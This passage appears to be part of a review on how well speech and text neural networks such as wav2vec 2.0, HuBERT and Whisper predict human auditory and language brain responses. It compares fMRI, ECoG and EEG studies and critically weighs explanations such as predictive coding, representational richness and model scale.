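- Deep Speech 2, a supervised recogniser trained on the same audiobooks with transcripts

Averaged over the whole cortex, the correlation was lowest for the frequency bands, at 0.024. The best layer of each self-supervised model had a higher correlation than the modulations and the articulatory features, and the best layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also outperformed Deep Speech 2. HuBERT's ninth layer had the highest correlation of all the speech models and came close to the word features, although HuBERT was trained without transcripts. Within the auditory cortex, this layer outperformed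 the word features.

Vaidya and colleagues then used variance partitioning to see what the layers had in common with the simpler features. The modulations and the articulatory features explained some brain activity that HuBERT's first layer did not, but nothing beyond what the ninth layer explained. The ninth layer also shared more explained variance with the word features than the first layer did, so it may carry some information about words, not just a better description of the sound.

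*Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues, 2023) compared models with the auditory system from the nerve to the speech cortex. The cortical data are ECoG recordings from nine English-speaking neurosurgery patients who listened to single sentences spoken by 402 people. The auditory nerve and midbrain data come from a detailed computer simulation of 50 and 100 neurons, respectively.

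Their baseline was a set of 208 features describing the speech's spectrum, loudness, pitch and phonetic properties. They divided the variance explained by a network layer by the variance explained by the baseline, so a score above 1 means the layer did better. For example, if the baseline explains 10% of an electrode's variance and the layer explains 12.3%, the score is 1.23. HuBERT's best layers scored as follows.

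| Area | Data | Best layer | Score relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulated, 50 neurons | First transformer layer | 1.40 |
| Midbrain | Simulated, 100 neurons | First transformer layer | 1.76 |
| Heschl's gyrus | Recorded, 53 electrodes | First transformer layer, though all 12 did about equally well | 1.03 (not significantly above 1) |
| Superior temporal gyrus | Recorded, 144 electrodes | Tenth transformer layer | 1.23 |

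The two largest gains are in the simulated areas, so they measure how well HuBERT matches another computer model, not a brain. In Heschl's gyrus, no layer significantly beat the baseline. The comparison also slightly favours the networks, because Li and colleagues chose the best time window for each layer but used a fixed 400-millisecond window for the baseline.

The size of the gain also depends on the network. Li and colleagues tested five, including wav2vec 2.0 with and without fine-tuning, and in the superior temporal gyrus their gains over the baseline ranged from 3.1% to 23.0%. HuBERT had the highest average score in every area except Heschl's gyrus.

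The weak result in Heschl's gyrus is compatible with the findings of Millet and colleagues, whose wav2vec 2.0 models scored highest there. Millet and colleagues reported the correlation itself, and activity in this area follows the sound closely enough that many kinds of features predict it well. A high score there is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about speech.

### How much comes from learning speech

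Millet and colleagues measured the effect of training by comparing their untrained wav2vec 2.0 with the versions trained on non-speech sounds, foreign speech and the listener's own language. Their 412 listeners were 351 English, 33 Mandarin and 28 French speakers. The trained models predicted activity in nearly all cortical areas and scored reliably higher than the untrained network.

The average gains were small. Training on non-speech sounds raised the correlation by 0.006 over no training, foreign speech added another 0.002, and the native language added 0.002 more. These averages cover the whole cortex, most of which responds little to speech, so the average score is only about 0.025, and the gains are larger relative to that score. All three differences are statistically reliable (p ≤ 10⁻⁹), though with 412 people even a tiny difference can be reliable.

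The appendix gives the scores by brain area for one part of the sample, the English speakers in the Narratives collection.

| Model | Whole cortex | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal gyrus | Superior temporal sulcus | Inferior frontal gyrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.019 | 0.192 | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Non-speech sounds | 0.022 | 0.205 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| Foreign speech | 0.024 | 0.211 | 0.086 | 0.059 | 0.031 |
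| Native speech | 0.025 | 0.214 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.117 | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.196 | 0.149 |

In Heschl's gyrus, the untrained network reached 90% of the native model's score. Training matters more farther from the primary auditory cortex. Millet and colleagues report that in the superior temporal gyrus and sulcus, the untrained model reached 67% of the native model's score and the model trained on non-speech sounds reached 87%. The high scores surprised the researchers at first, but they suggest that the auditory cortex should also be tuned to non-speech sounds because it constantly receives them.

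These percentages compare correlations, which makes the untrained model look closer to the native one than it is. In the temporal speech areas, the untrained model explains about 45% as much variance as the native model (67% by correlation), so training roughly doubles the variance explained. The model trained only on non-speech sounds still explains about 76% as much variance as the native model (87% by correlation).

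Millet and colleagues' appendix shows that wav2vec 2.0 reaches only 19% of the noise ceiling on average, though their statement that it remains well below the ceiling, "19% on average", could be read as 19% short of it. They divided each voxel's score by that voxel's own ceiling and averaged the results over all voxels, which gave 18.8%. The same calculation gives 13.9% for the untrained network. Dividing wav2vec 2.0's average score by the average ceiling would instead give about 21%.

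The figure covers only listeners from Narratives, not the French or Mandarin speakers. It is also a share of the possible correlation, so at 19% of a voxel's ceiling, a model explains less than 4% of the explainable variance. But the average includes many voxels with low ceilings. Among the tenth of voxels with the highest ceilings, the native model reached 38%.

### The listener's own language

If a model's training language affects it the way a native language affects a listener, the model trained on a listener's own language should predict that person's brain activity best. Millet and colleagues found this advantage on average, mainly in the superior temporal sulcus and the middle temporal gyrus just below it.

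The gain of 0.002 is hard to interpret, though, because Millet and colleagues report it for all listeners together, and 85% of them were English speakers. It therefore depends mostly on how the English-trained model compares with the French- and Mandarin-trained ones. If the English recordings produced a better model overall, the average would show a native advantage even if the French and Mandarin speakers had none. Millet and Dunbar had this problem in their listening experiments, where one training run produced a model that predicted both language groups better.

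Li and colleagues played English and Mandarin speech to English and Mandarin speakers, who understood only their own language. They trained one HuBERT on English and another on Mandarin. The English model predicted responses in the superior temporal gyrus of English speakers better when they listened to English than when they listened to Mandarin. This gap in the relative score grew from 0.16 after the convolutional layers to 0.31 by the tenth transformer layer. For the Mandarin model and Mandarin speakers, the gap favoured Mandarin and grew from 0.29 after the convolutional layers to 0.41 at the ninth transformer layer. A spectrogram predicted responses to both languages about equally well in each group.

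These gaps are much larger than the gain in Millet and colleagues, but they come from changing the language of the speech while keeping the listeners and the model the same. English speakers hearing Mandarin don't understand the words, and the English model wasn't trained on Mandarin, so either fact could produce the gap. To separate the two, researchers need to test models trained on different languages against the same brain recordings, as Millet and colleagues did.

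The small amount of English data may also have contributed. The three Mandarin speakers completed only two five-minute blocks of English but six blocks of Mandarin. Scarce data hurts a regression on a layer with hundreds of numbers more than one on 208 features, which could lower the relative score for English. This can't explain the gap in the English speakers, who heard similar amounts of both languages. Li and colleagues calculated their statistics over electrodes, not people, so the results may not hold for other listeners.

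Recurrent networks trained to recognise speech developed a brain-like way of processing it only if they had learned from speech in a specific language, according to Columbia University's *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages* (2026), an account of work by Nima Mesgarani and colleagues. The researchers plan to test whether this matches how people process native and foreign speech.

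### Everyday sounds instead of stories

The studies above all used speech models to predict responses to continuous speech or sentences. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, tested a wider range of networks on 165 two-second everyday sounds, including speech, music and environmental noises. They used fMRI recordings from two earlier experiments, one with 8 people and the other with 20. Each voxel's response to a sound was a single number, which they predicted from a network's activity averaged over the same sound, using a regression fitted on 83 sounds and tested on the other 82.

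Tuckute and colleagues compared 19 trained networks with the spectrotemporal modulations that Vaidya and colleagues also used as a baseline. Other developers had built nine of the networks for tasks such as speech recognition, separating talkers or describing sounds in words. One of these nine was a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to transcribe speech. Tuckute and colleagues had trained the other ten themselves to recognise words, speakers, sound events or musical genres.

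All ten of Tuckute and colleagues' own networks beat the baseline, but only about half of the nine others did, and some fell far below it. A network can therefore do its task well and still predict responses in the auditory cortex poorly. Tuckute and colleagues could not say why some failed, because the nine networks differ in architecture, training data and task all at once. Even the best models fell well short of the noise ceiling.

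Shuffling the learned weights within each stage of a network made every network worse than the baseline. This is compatible with the high scores Millet and colleagues found for an untrained model, because an untrained network can reach most of a trained network's score and still do no better than good acoustic features.

Their own networks allowed more controlled comparisons. Networks trained to recognise words or speakers in background noise predicted brain responses better than the same networks trained on clean speech. This held for both tasks, two architectures and both sets of recordings. Networks trained on words or speakers were generally best at predicting the part of the cortical response that is selective for speech, while networks trained on general sound events were best at predicting the parts selective for pitch and music. A network trained on words, speakers and sound events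 together had the best overall score.

The standard wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models learned from clean audiobooks, so noisier training audio might improve their brain scores too, but Tuckute and colleagues tested this only on supervised networks. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) provides closer evidence about self-supervised learning. It extended the comparison to 36 models on the same recordings, mostly by adding recent self-supervised models that learn to fill in hidden parts of speech, music and environmental sounds. These models generally predicted auditory cortex responses better than the older ones.

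One of them, EnCodecMAE, predicted brain responses considerably worse when trained only on clean speech than when trained only on music. Versions trained on a mixture of sounds also did better than the speech-only version. Dasheng did relatively poorly compared with the base EnCodecMAE, despite learning from 272,000 hours of audio rather than about 11,000. Pepino and colleagues suspect that Dasheng's training audio contained too little background sound, because almost all of it came from a collection of YouTube videos in which sound and picture were closely linked.

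The poor result for speech-only training partly reflects the test, since many of the 165 sounds are not speech. Models trained on a mixture of sounds did better than those trained only on speech, even for the speech-selective part of the response. But this part still covers all 165 sounds, so a model also has to predict a weak response to a barking dog or a piano. In contrast, when people listened to stories, Millet and colleagues found that speech-trained models predicted responses better than the one trained on non-speech sounds. The best training audio thus seems to depend on what listeners hear in the scanner.

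Pepino and colleagues also asked whether models that do better on practical tasks predict brain responses better. They averaged each model's performance on six tasks, from recognising spoken commands to classifying musical genres. This average correlated with how well the models predicted brain responses, at 0.85 in one set of recordings and 0.91 in the other. Leaving out four models that did badly on the tasks lowered the correlations to about 0.73 and 0.72. With RSA, leaving out these models lowered the correlations from almost 0.8 to about 0.5.

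They interpret the pattern as support for the idea that different systems converge on similar representations as they get better at many tasks. The support is weakest for speech. Without the four poor models, accuracy on spoken commands correlated with how well models predicted brain responses at only 0.27 and 0.31 in the two sets of recordings, compared with 0.69 in both sets for accuracy at classifying environmental sounds. Better speech recognition alone is therefore not enough to improve predictions of auditory cortex responses, at least for these sounds.

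### Do labels help?

Training with labels makes little difference to regression scores. Millet and colleagues trained the wav2vec 2.0 architecture on the same 600 hours with and without phoneme labels, and the self-supervised version scored 0.002 higher on average. In the superior temporal sulcus, the scores were 0.063 without labels and 0.060 with them, while in Heschl's gyrus they were 0.214 and 0.213. This comparison isolates the effect of labels better than the one between HuBERT and Deep Speech 2 in Vaidya and colleagues, because those networks also differ in architecture.

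Li and colleagues similarly found that self-supervised networks matched or beat supervised ones. Fine-tuning on transcripts did not improve the overall prediction of the superior temporal gyrus and worsened predictions from the deep layers. They suggest that self-supervised models keep information that the brain responds to but a speech recogniser does not need, such as intonation and the speaker's identity. Pepino and colleagues found no significant difference between two self-supervised models and versions of them fine-tuned to detect sound events.

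*Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* (2025) tested speech models differently, by simulating auditory fMRI experiments on them and checking whether they reproduced response patterns characteristic of the human auditory cortex. Models trained on labels for units smaller than words, such as phonemes, reproduced the patterns best. Self-supervised models and models trained on whole-word labels did worse.

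The two kinds of test can disagree because a regression score averages over many moments of sound, while an experiment isolates a particular effect, such as a difference between two conditions, so a model can score well on regression without reproducing that effect. The advantage of phoneme-level training agrees with the listening tests of Millet and Dunbar, where a recogniser trained on phonemes predicted the differences between French and English listeners better than any self-supervised model. Good regression scores are therefore not enough to show that self-supervised models represent speech the way the auditory cortex does.

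### Do deeper layers match later areas?

The auditory system and neural networks both process sound in stages. If the stages correspond, early layers should best predict the areas that receive sound first, and deeper layers the areas further along. Kell and colleagues reported such an order in 2018 for a network trained to recognize words and musical genres. Its middle layers best predicted the primary auditory cortex, and its deeper layers the areas around it. Later studies mostly found a similar pattern.

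| | Primary auditory cortex | Later areas |
|---|---|---|
| Millet and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 | First transformer layers | Deeper layers in the superior temporal sulcus and inferior frontal gyrus |
| Vaidya and colleagues, HuBERT | Relative preference for lower layers | Upper-middle layers in the angular gyrus and precuneus, areas involved in meaning |
| Li and colleagues, HuBERT | All transformer layers about equal | Tenth transformer layer in the superior temporal gyrus |
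| Tuckute and colleagues, 15 audio models | Earlier to middle stages | Deeper stages in all three neighbouring regions |

Wav2vec 2.0's first transformer layers come after seven convolutional layers, so their match with the primary auditory cortex is consistent with Kell and colleagues' finding that middle stages match this area. The convolutional layers predicted brain responses less well than the transformer layers. The last layers are rarely the best predictors. Vaidya and colleagues found that scores dropped in the deepest layers, and Tuckute and colleagues found that the deepest stages were almost never the best match for any voxel. The layers therefore follow the order of brain areas in only part of the network.

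Millet and colleagues found the smoothest progression, which extended into the motor areas. They chose the best layer for each person and voxel, then averaged these choices over all 412 people. Scores in the frontal areas are so low (0.034 on average in the inferior frontal gyrus) that the best layer for one person is largely a matter of chance. Averaging reduces this noise, but they caution that it may also hide sharper divisions between areas in individual brains.

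To measure how strong the pattern is, Vaidya and colleagues tabulated how well each HuBERT layer predicted each voxel, subtracted each layer's and each voxel's average, and looked for the main way in which voxels still differed. The contrast between lower and upper-middle layers accounted for 57% of the remaining variation, while every other pattern accounted for less than 10%. Voxels that the upper-middle layers predicted relatively well also tended to be predicted well by the word features (a correlation of 0.45), and voxels that the lower layers predicted relatively well tended to be predicted well by acoustic features (0.33).

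These correlations are moderate. The upper-middle layers predicted best over most of the cortex, and in the primary auditory cortex the lower layers only matched them. Because the averages were subtracted, a "preference" for lower layers there means that their disadvantage is smaller than elsewhere, not necessarily that they predict best.

The ECoG recordings provide weaker support for a full match between the order of layers and the order of brain areas. HuBERT's early layers best matched simulated responses of the auditory nerve and midbrain, and a deep layer best matched recordings from the superior temporal gyrus, but no layer stood out for Heschl's gyrus, which lies between them. Only one of the three areas that fit the order was therefore recorded rather than simulated. Li and colleagues point out that the superior temporal gyrus also receives input directly from the thalamus, a relay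 station below the cortex, so speech may not pass through the cortical areas one after another.

The best-predicting layer also differed among electrodes within the superior temporal gyrus, so the area does not correspond to one depth in the network. At 83 of the 144 electrodes, activity lasted throughout the sentence, and the deep layers predicted it best, although layers 6 to 12 did not differ significantly from one another. The other 61 electrodes responded mainly at the start of a sentence. Layer 5 predicted their activity best, but its advantage was significant only over the first transformer layer.

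To explain why depth helps, Li and colleagues examined HuBERT's attention weights, which determine how much each frame of sound contributes to the representation of another. They compared the weights with templates that put all the weight on, for example, the previous phoneme or syllable. Deeper layers matched these templates better, though not in an untrained network, and the layers that matched better also better predicted responses in the superior temporal gyrus. This correlation is across only 12 layers, and any two properties that increase with depth would be correlated. But it did not appear when English or Mandarin speakers listened to the language they did not know, so depth alone probably doesn't explain it. Li and colleagues stress that they have not shown a causal link.

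Tuckute and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that model layers follow the order of brain areas. In the 15 models that beat the baseline, deeper stages consistently matched the regions around the primary auditory cortex, in both sets of recordings. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the weights, so it comes from what the networks learned and not just from deeper stages covering longer stretches of sound. But the three surrounding regions did not differ reliably from one another, so the order has only two steps, the primary auditory cortex and the regions around it.

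Regression and RSA both matched later brain regions to deeper model stages, but the exact stages they matched to a given region in a given model were only weakly related (R² = 0.21). The highest possible R² was about 0.9, since each method gave nearly the same answer in both sets of recordings. Claims that, say, layer 9 corresponds to a particular area therefore deserve little weight.

Thompson, Bengio and colleagues (2021) reported that training networks to recognise speech made them more similar to the human auditory pathway but did not produce a shared hierarchy of acoustic features.

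Pepino and colleagues tracked how similar EnCodecMAE's layers were to brain responses as the model trained. Similarity rose early, although it is not part of the training objective, and it rose faster in the last layers than in the first. In the first 100,000 training steps, layers 7 and 8 became less similar to the primary auditory cortex but stayed among the most similar to the region behind it. Self-supervised learning can thus produce differences between layers that resemble the differences between these brain areas.

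### Layer order in EEG

Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing*, looked for the same order in EEG. Twenty native English speakers listened to 16 one-minute speech clips mixed with equally loud noise from roadsides or sports grounds. They also watched video of such places, which did or did not match the noise. The researchers ran the same material through AV-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT that also processes video, before and after fine-tuning it to transcribe speech in noise. They then compared the model with the EEG using RSA, with distances between whole clips.

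When the video matched the noise, all the layers resembled the EEG at most electrodes, and the similarity increased up to the eleventh of the 12 layers. When the video did not match, only the first layer of the pre-trained model showed any similarity, and the fine-tuned model showed none. Luo and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's result to its training, which used only matching video. But the pre-trained model also lost nearly all its similarity, and a listener can follow speech whether or not the video matches the noise. The similarity may therefore depend partly on the noise and video rather than on speech.

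To separate sound from language, Luo and colleagues fitted a regression from four features to the EEG: the loudness of the speech, the loudness of the noise, the start of each word and how unexpected each word was. They used the regression to generate the EEG response to each feature alone, and compared these responses with the model's layers. In the pre-trained model, layers 1 to 7 were more similar to the responses to loudness, while layers 9 to 11 were more similar to the responses to words. After fine-tuning, the layers were more similar to the word responses from layer 6 onward.

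This looks like the order that the fMRI studies found, but the evidence is less direct. The generated response to word starts is a smoothed copy of the word starts, with a shape taken from the EEG. A deep layer that encodes when words begin will therefore resemble this response, whether or not the brain processes words later than loudness. The result mainly shows that AV-HuBERT's layers progress from sound to words, as probes had already shown for similar models.

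Matching model layers to brain areas is difficult partly because the brain's order continues beyond the auditory cortex. *Condition-Dependent Representational Alignment between Whisper and the Human Speech Network* (2025) compared the smallest Whisper model with fMRI data from 25 people. For clean sentences, the best match was between Whisper's decoder, which produces the words, and the left middle frontal gyrus. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 have no decoder. In Columbia University's account, Mesgarani also notes that his group's model has a single pathway, while in people the left hemisphere is far more dominant than the right in high-level language tasks.

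## Which properties of the models produce the match with the brain?

A layer could match a brain area for several reasons. It might preserve acoustic detail, identify phones and words, or capture some of the meaning. Some researchers credit the training objective, because the brain may also learn by predicting its input. The match could also arise because any layer gives the regression hundreds of varied numbers, some of which happen to correlate with the brain signal. Larger models also tend to score higher, which could be due to any of these factors.

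The explanations for the match overlap, since a model that learns to fill in missing speech also learns phones and some words. Researchers therefore try to remove or account for one kind of information at a time and measure how much of the match remains.

### Features that people can interpret

Shimizu and colleagues compared the largest versions of Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM with six sets of interpretable features, using ECoG recordings from nine podcast listeners.

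| Feature set | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | Energy in 32 frequency bands over the preceding half second |
| Gabor filter bank | How fast the energy changes over time and across frequencies |
| Speech presence | The probability that someone is speaking |
| Phonetic | How often each of 39 English phonemes occurred in the preceding half second |
| Syntactic | Parts of speech and grammatical roles of the words |
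| Semantic | GPT-4's answers to 56 yes/no questions about the meaning of each word |

In variance partitioning, the six feature sets together accounted for more than 95% of the variance explained by the speech models' earliest layers and more than 75% of that explained by their last layers. Features that researchers already had can therefore explain most of the match.

This does not make the match purely acoustic, because two of the six sets describe grammar and meaning, and a layer that matched the brain through meaning alone could also share most of its variance with the six sets. Results for single sets are more informative. In the middle and late layers, each speech model captured about 95% of the brain activity that the phonetic features explain. For the spectrogram, this share was highest in the early layers, at 80% to 90%, and fell with depth to 61% in HuBERT, 73% in WavLM and 71%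 in Whisper. The shares for syntax and meaning rose gradually and peaked later than the phonetic share.

The spectrogram share fell only slightly in WavLM and Whisper because their deeper layers represent longer stretches of sound, but less precisely. In Heschl's gyrus, the variance that Whisper shared with a half-second spectrogram fell with depth, while in the superior temporal gyrus it rose until about layer 16. Earlier research found that the superior temporal gyrus integrates sound over longer periods than Heschl's gyrus. Deeper layers may therefore match later auditory areas partly because both represent longer stretches of sound.

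The variance that only the speech models explained grew with depth and model size, and was largest in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus. Shimizu and colleagues could not identify all of its sources, but they did test whether the models capture meaning. In part of Broca's area, they measured how much the semantic features added to the other five feature sets, and found that including a model's layer in the regression reduced this contribution by about 40%. The models therefore capture some of the meaning that matters to this area but miss more than half of it.

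This overlap grew with model size and with the amount of audio the model received, up to 5 seconds for HuBERT and WavLM and 30 seconds for Whisper. Acoustic features usually act over shorter periods, so the growth with context suggests that the overlap reflects meaning rather than some overlooked acoustic feature. But the recordings cover a single half-hour podcast, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a feature.

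### Removing sound from a speech model

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, used a different method and reached a more negative conclusion about meaning. They used fMRI recordings of six people who both read and listened to the same stories, and removed simple features from the models before predicting brain activity:

1. Fit a ridge regression that predicts each number in a layer from a simple feature, such as the number of phonemes in each two-second clip.
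2. Subtract the prediction from the layer. If one of the layer's numbers rises by 0.2 with each additional phoneme, subtract 0.2 times the phoneme count.
3. Predict brain activity from what remains and compare the result with that of the original layer.

The features ranged from spectrograms and MFCCs to counts of letters, words and pairs of adjacent phones. The speech models were wav2vec 2.0 base and Whisper small, and the text models were BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5. The table summarises the results for listening. In the table, "language areas" are regions beyond the auditory cortex, including the inferior frontal and angular gyri.

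| | Early auditory areas | Language areas |
|---|---|---|
| Speech models, original | Very high match | High match, but below the text models |
| Speech models, features removed | Considerable match remains | Chance |
| Text models, original | Very high match | Very high match |
| Text models, features removed | Almost nothing remains | Most of the match remains |

Removing one set of 108 phonological features, such as whether a sound is a vowel or a consonant, reduced wav2vec 2.0's match with the language areas by 80% to 100%. But for the early auditory areas, the speech models contained useful information that none of the simple features captured.

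The method removes everything in the layer that varies linearly with a feature, including any meaning that varies with it. For example, a clip with many phonemes may also differ in vocabulary and grammar. A fall to chance therefore does not prove that a speech model contains no meaning. However, the text models kept most of their match under the same procedure, so it does not remove all information about meaning. Oota and colleagues got the same results when they gave the speech models up to 64 seconds of audio, so the short clips do not explain the results.

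The conflict with Shimizu and colleagues may be due largely to model size. The base wav2vec 2.0 has 12 transformer layers, whereas the largest HuBERT has 48, and the overlap with the semantic features grew with size. Oota and colleagues also averaged their main results over layers, which could hide a little semantic information in the deep layers. Still, both studies found that speech models capture the sounds of speech much better than its meaning. Text models also matched the language areas better than HuBERT and Whisper did in all three fMRI datasets that Binhuraib and colleagues tested, although the study's choice of layers put the speech models at a disadvantage.

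### What wav2vec 2.0 shares with a text model

Text models receive no sound, yet they also predict activity in the auditory cortex. *Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* compares wav2vec 2.0 with GPT-2 on ECoG recordings from 16 people who listened to 599 separate sentences. Both models predicted the brain activity better than a spectrogram did. Wav2vec 2.0 was more accurate than GPT-2 throughout the cortex, but nearly half of the variance in their predictions for the auditory cortex was shared.

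The researchers used canonical correlation analysis to isolate what GPT-2 and wav2vec 2.0 had in common. This method finds a weighted sum of the numbers in each model's representation so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs. The first 50 pairs captured the shared part of the models' brain predictions. After this part was removed, wav2vec 2.0 still helped predict brain responses but GPT-2 predicted little, which explains wav2vec 2.0's lead.

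The researchers then split the shared part into acoustic information, the meanings of individual words, and context. To isolate context, they took a middle layer of GPT-2 and removed whatever its first layer could predict. The contextual part predicted brain activity about as well as the whole shared part, and much better than the acoustic or word-meaning parts. They concluded that a speech model can learn linguistically relevant information from sound alone.

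"Context" may include something simpler than grammar or meaning, though. The researchers held each word's GPT-2 vector constant for as long as the word lasted, which gave the regression the timing of the words. GPT-2 also received the words of each sentence in order, so its vectors can encode how far into the sentence a word is. Such vectors would predict activity at the electrodes that Li and colleagues found to respond mainly at the start of a sentence. Consistent with this reading, Oota and colleagues found that letter and word counts explained almost all of the text models' match with the early auditory areas.

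### Prediction or rich features

One explanation is predictive coding, the theory that the brain makes predictions about the future and refines them according to what happens (Antonello, 2026, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*). On this account, models resemble the brain because both learn by predicting. The rival view is that a model matches the brain because it has learned useful features of language, which any sufficiently demanding task could have taught it.

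Results from speech models cast some doubt on whether prediction is essential to the match. In the study by Millet and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 matched the brain almost as well when it learned from phoneme labels as when it learned by self-supervision. Its self-supervised training also differs from predicting the future, because the model fills in hidden speech using the context on both sides.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) tests the two accounts by comparing layers of the same model. It measures the richness of each layer by its intrinsic dimension. A layer's vectors lie near a surface, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when rolled up in three-dimensional space. Likewise, a layer may output 768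 numbers per frame while its vectors vary in far fewer independent ways.

To estimate the dimension, researchers measure how quickly they find more neighbours as they move away from a point. If points lie evenly on a surface of dimension $d$, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. The distance to the $2k$-th nearest neighbour, divided by the distance to the $k$-th, is then roughly

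$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

The ratio is about 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Cheng and colleagues estimated the dimension by fitting the distribution of these ratios over all points. They used 10,000 random stretches of audiobook speech per speech model, so the dimension describes how the layer handles speech in general, not the stories people heard in the scanner.

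To test the predictive account, they trained a linear readout on each layer to predict the next token, a unit of text or sound. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to the correct token, so a low value means good prediction. If good prediction produces the match with the brain, the correlation between surprisal and brain scores across layers should be close to −1. If rich features produce it, the correlation between intrinsic dimension and brain scores should be close to 1. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

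| Correlation with brain score across layers | WavLM base-plus | WavLM large | Whisper large | Six text models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI: intrinsic dimension | −0.14 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| fMRI: surprisal | 0.85 | 0.83 | −0.98 | −0.63 |
| ECoG: intrinsic dimension | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| ECoG: surprisal | −0.09 | 0.60 | −0.64 | −0.31 |

In the large WavLM, layers that were worse at predicting the next token matched the brain better, which is the opposite of what the predictive account implies. The text models predicted the next token best from their last layer, but the layer that matched the brain best was 40% to 70% of the way through the model. When one regression included both surprisal and intrinsic dimension as predictors of the fMRI scores of all the models, the effect of surprisal disappeared, while that of intrinsic dimension remained.

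The evidence is weaker for speech models than for text models. In Whisper, intrinsic dimension and next-token surprisal track brain scores equally well. In the smaller WavLM, intrinsic dimension does not track the scores at all, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the model's match with low-level processing in the auditory cortex. Among the speech models, intrinsic dimension clearly tracks the scores better only in the large WavLM. But WavLM was trained to identify hidden frames, not the next token, so a poor correlation with next-token surprisal is weaker evidence about its own training objective.

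High dimension alone does not produce a strong match with the brain. Cheng and colleagues gave each word a random vector, passed it through random functions to make feature sets of increasing dimension, and predicted brain activity from those. The fMRI score levelled off at about 0.04, whereas trained layers with a lower intrinsic dimension scored above 0.1. They therefore see intrinsic dimension as a sign that a layer has learned rich features of language, not as the cause of the match. Intrinsic dimension also does not identify those features, but their probes suggest that meaning is easiest to extract near the layers with the highest dimension, while acoustic features are clearest in the early layers.

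*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) tests whether text models correlate with fMRI responses only because their representations have so many dimensions. The correlations remained after the number of dimensions was reduced, so high dimensionality does not explain them on its own.

One result from text models favours prediction as the explanation for the match. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* estimates how much each layer contributes to predicting the next word, and finds that the layers that contribute most also tend to match the brain better. This is compatible with the surprisal results, because a middle layer can contribute much to a prediction that only the last layer can express.

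### Does the brain respond to a word before it begins?

The predictive account also has more direct evidence from the brain. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein and colleagues used word vectors to predict ECoG activity around the start of each word in a story. A word's vector predicted activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, which they took as a sign that listeners represent a word before they hear it.

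But neighbouring words are related, which offers another explanation. If the current word is "Holmes", the previous one was probably "Sherlock". A regression can use this relation to predict the brain's response to the previous word from the vector of the current one, even if the brain predicts nothing.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which cannot predict upcoming words. They first reproduced the effect with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. They then found that a word's vector also predicted the sound that came before that word. In the more natural recordings, it did so better for predictable words, a pattern that researchers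 had taken as another sign of prediction when they saw it in the brain. Even a random vector for each word predicted the earlier sound.

Goldstein and colleagues had tried to exclude this explanation by dropping repeated pairs of words. Schönmann and colleagues found that the effect in the acoustics survived both this correction and the removal of everything in a word's vector that the previous word could predict, so neither correction is sufficient.

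In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) tested whether listeners activate words before hearing them. If they do, a regression fitted to the brain's response after a word begins should also work on the activity before it. They used about ten hours of MEG and the same kind of ECoG recordings as Goldstein and colleagues. A regression fitted about 300 milliseconds into the word worked on at most the last 400 milliseconds of activity before it, although word vectors predicted activity up to a second before. Adding the vectors of future words improved the predictions only once people had heard those words, while adding those of past words helped well after the words had ended.

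The new studies undermine the use of encoding models as direct evidence of prediction. They used text models and word vectors, not wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, but the same problem would affect any study that used a speech model's representation of upcoming sound to predict current brain activity. Listeners may still predict upcoming words. People read expected words faster, and brain responses after a word begins depend on how predictable it was, though these effects could also arise because a predictable word is easier to combine with what came before.

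### Larger models

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* gives the clearest figures on model size. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth compared five versions of Whisper, with encoders of 8 million to 637 million parameters (adjustable weights), using fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. The average correlation over the cortex rose by about 32% for each tenfold increase in size. HuBERT and WavLM showed comparable improvements.

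For the text models in the OPT family, the gain was only 4.4% per tenfold increase. The researchers caution that this exaggerates the difference from the speech models, because the smallest Whisper models are much smaller than any of the text models and start from a low score. OPT scores stopped rising beyond about 30 billion parameters, which they attribute to the regression having too many features for the available data. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters outputs 9,216 numbers per token. With four time delays, that makes 36,864 features, more than the 33,000 brain images available for fitting. The largest Whisper model gives only 5,120 features, and they saw no plateau for the speech models.

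Using more brain data improved scores even more than using larger models. Fitting on ten times as many stories raised the large Whisper model's score by 144%, so comparisons between models depend heavily on how long each person spent in the scanner.

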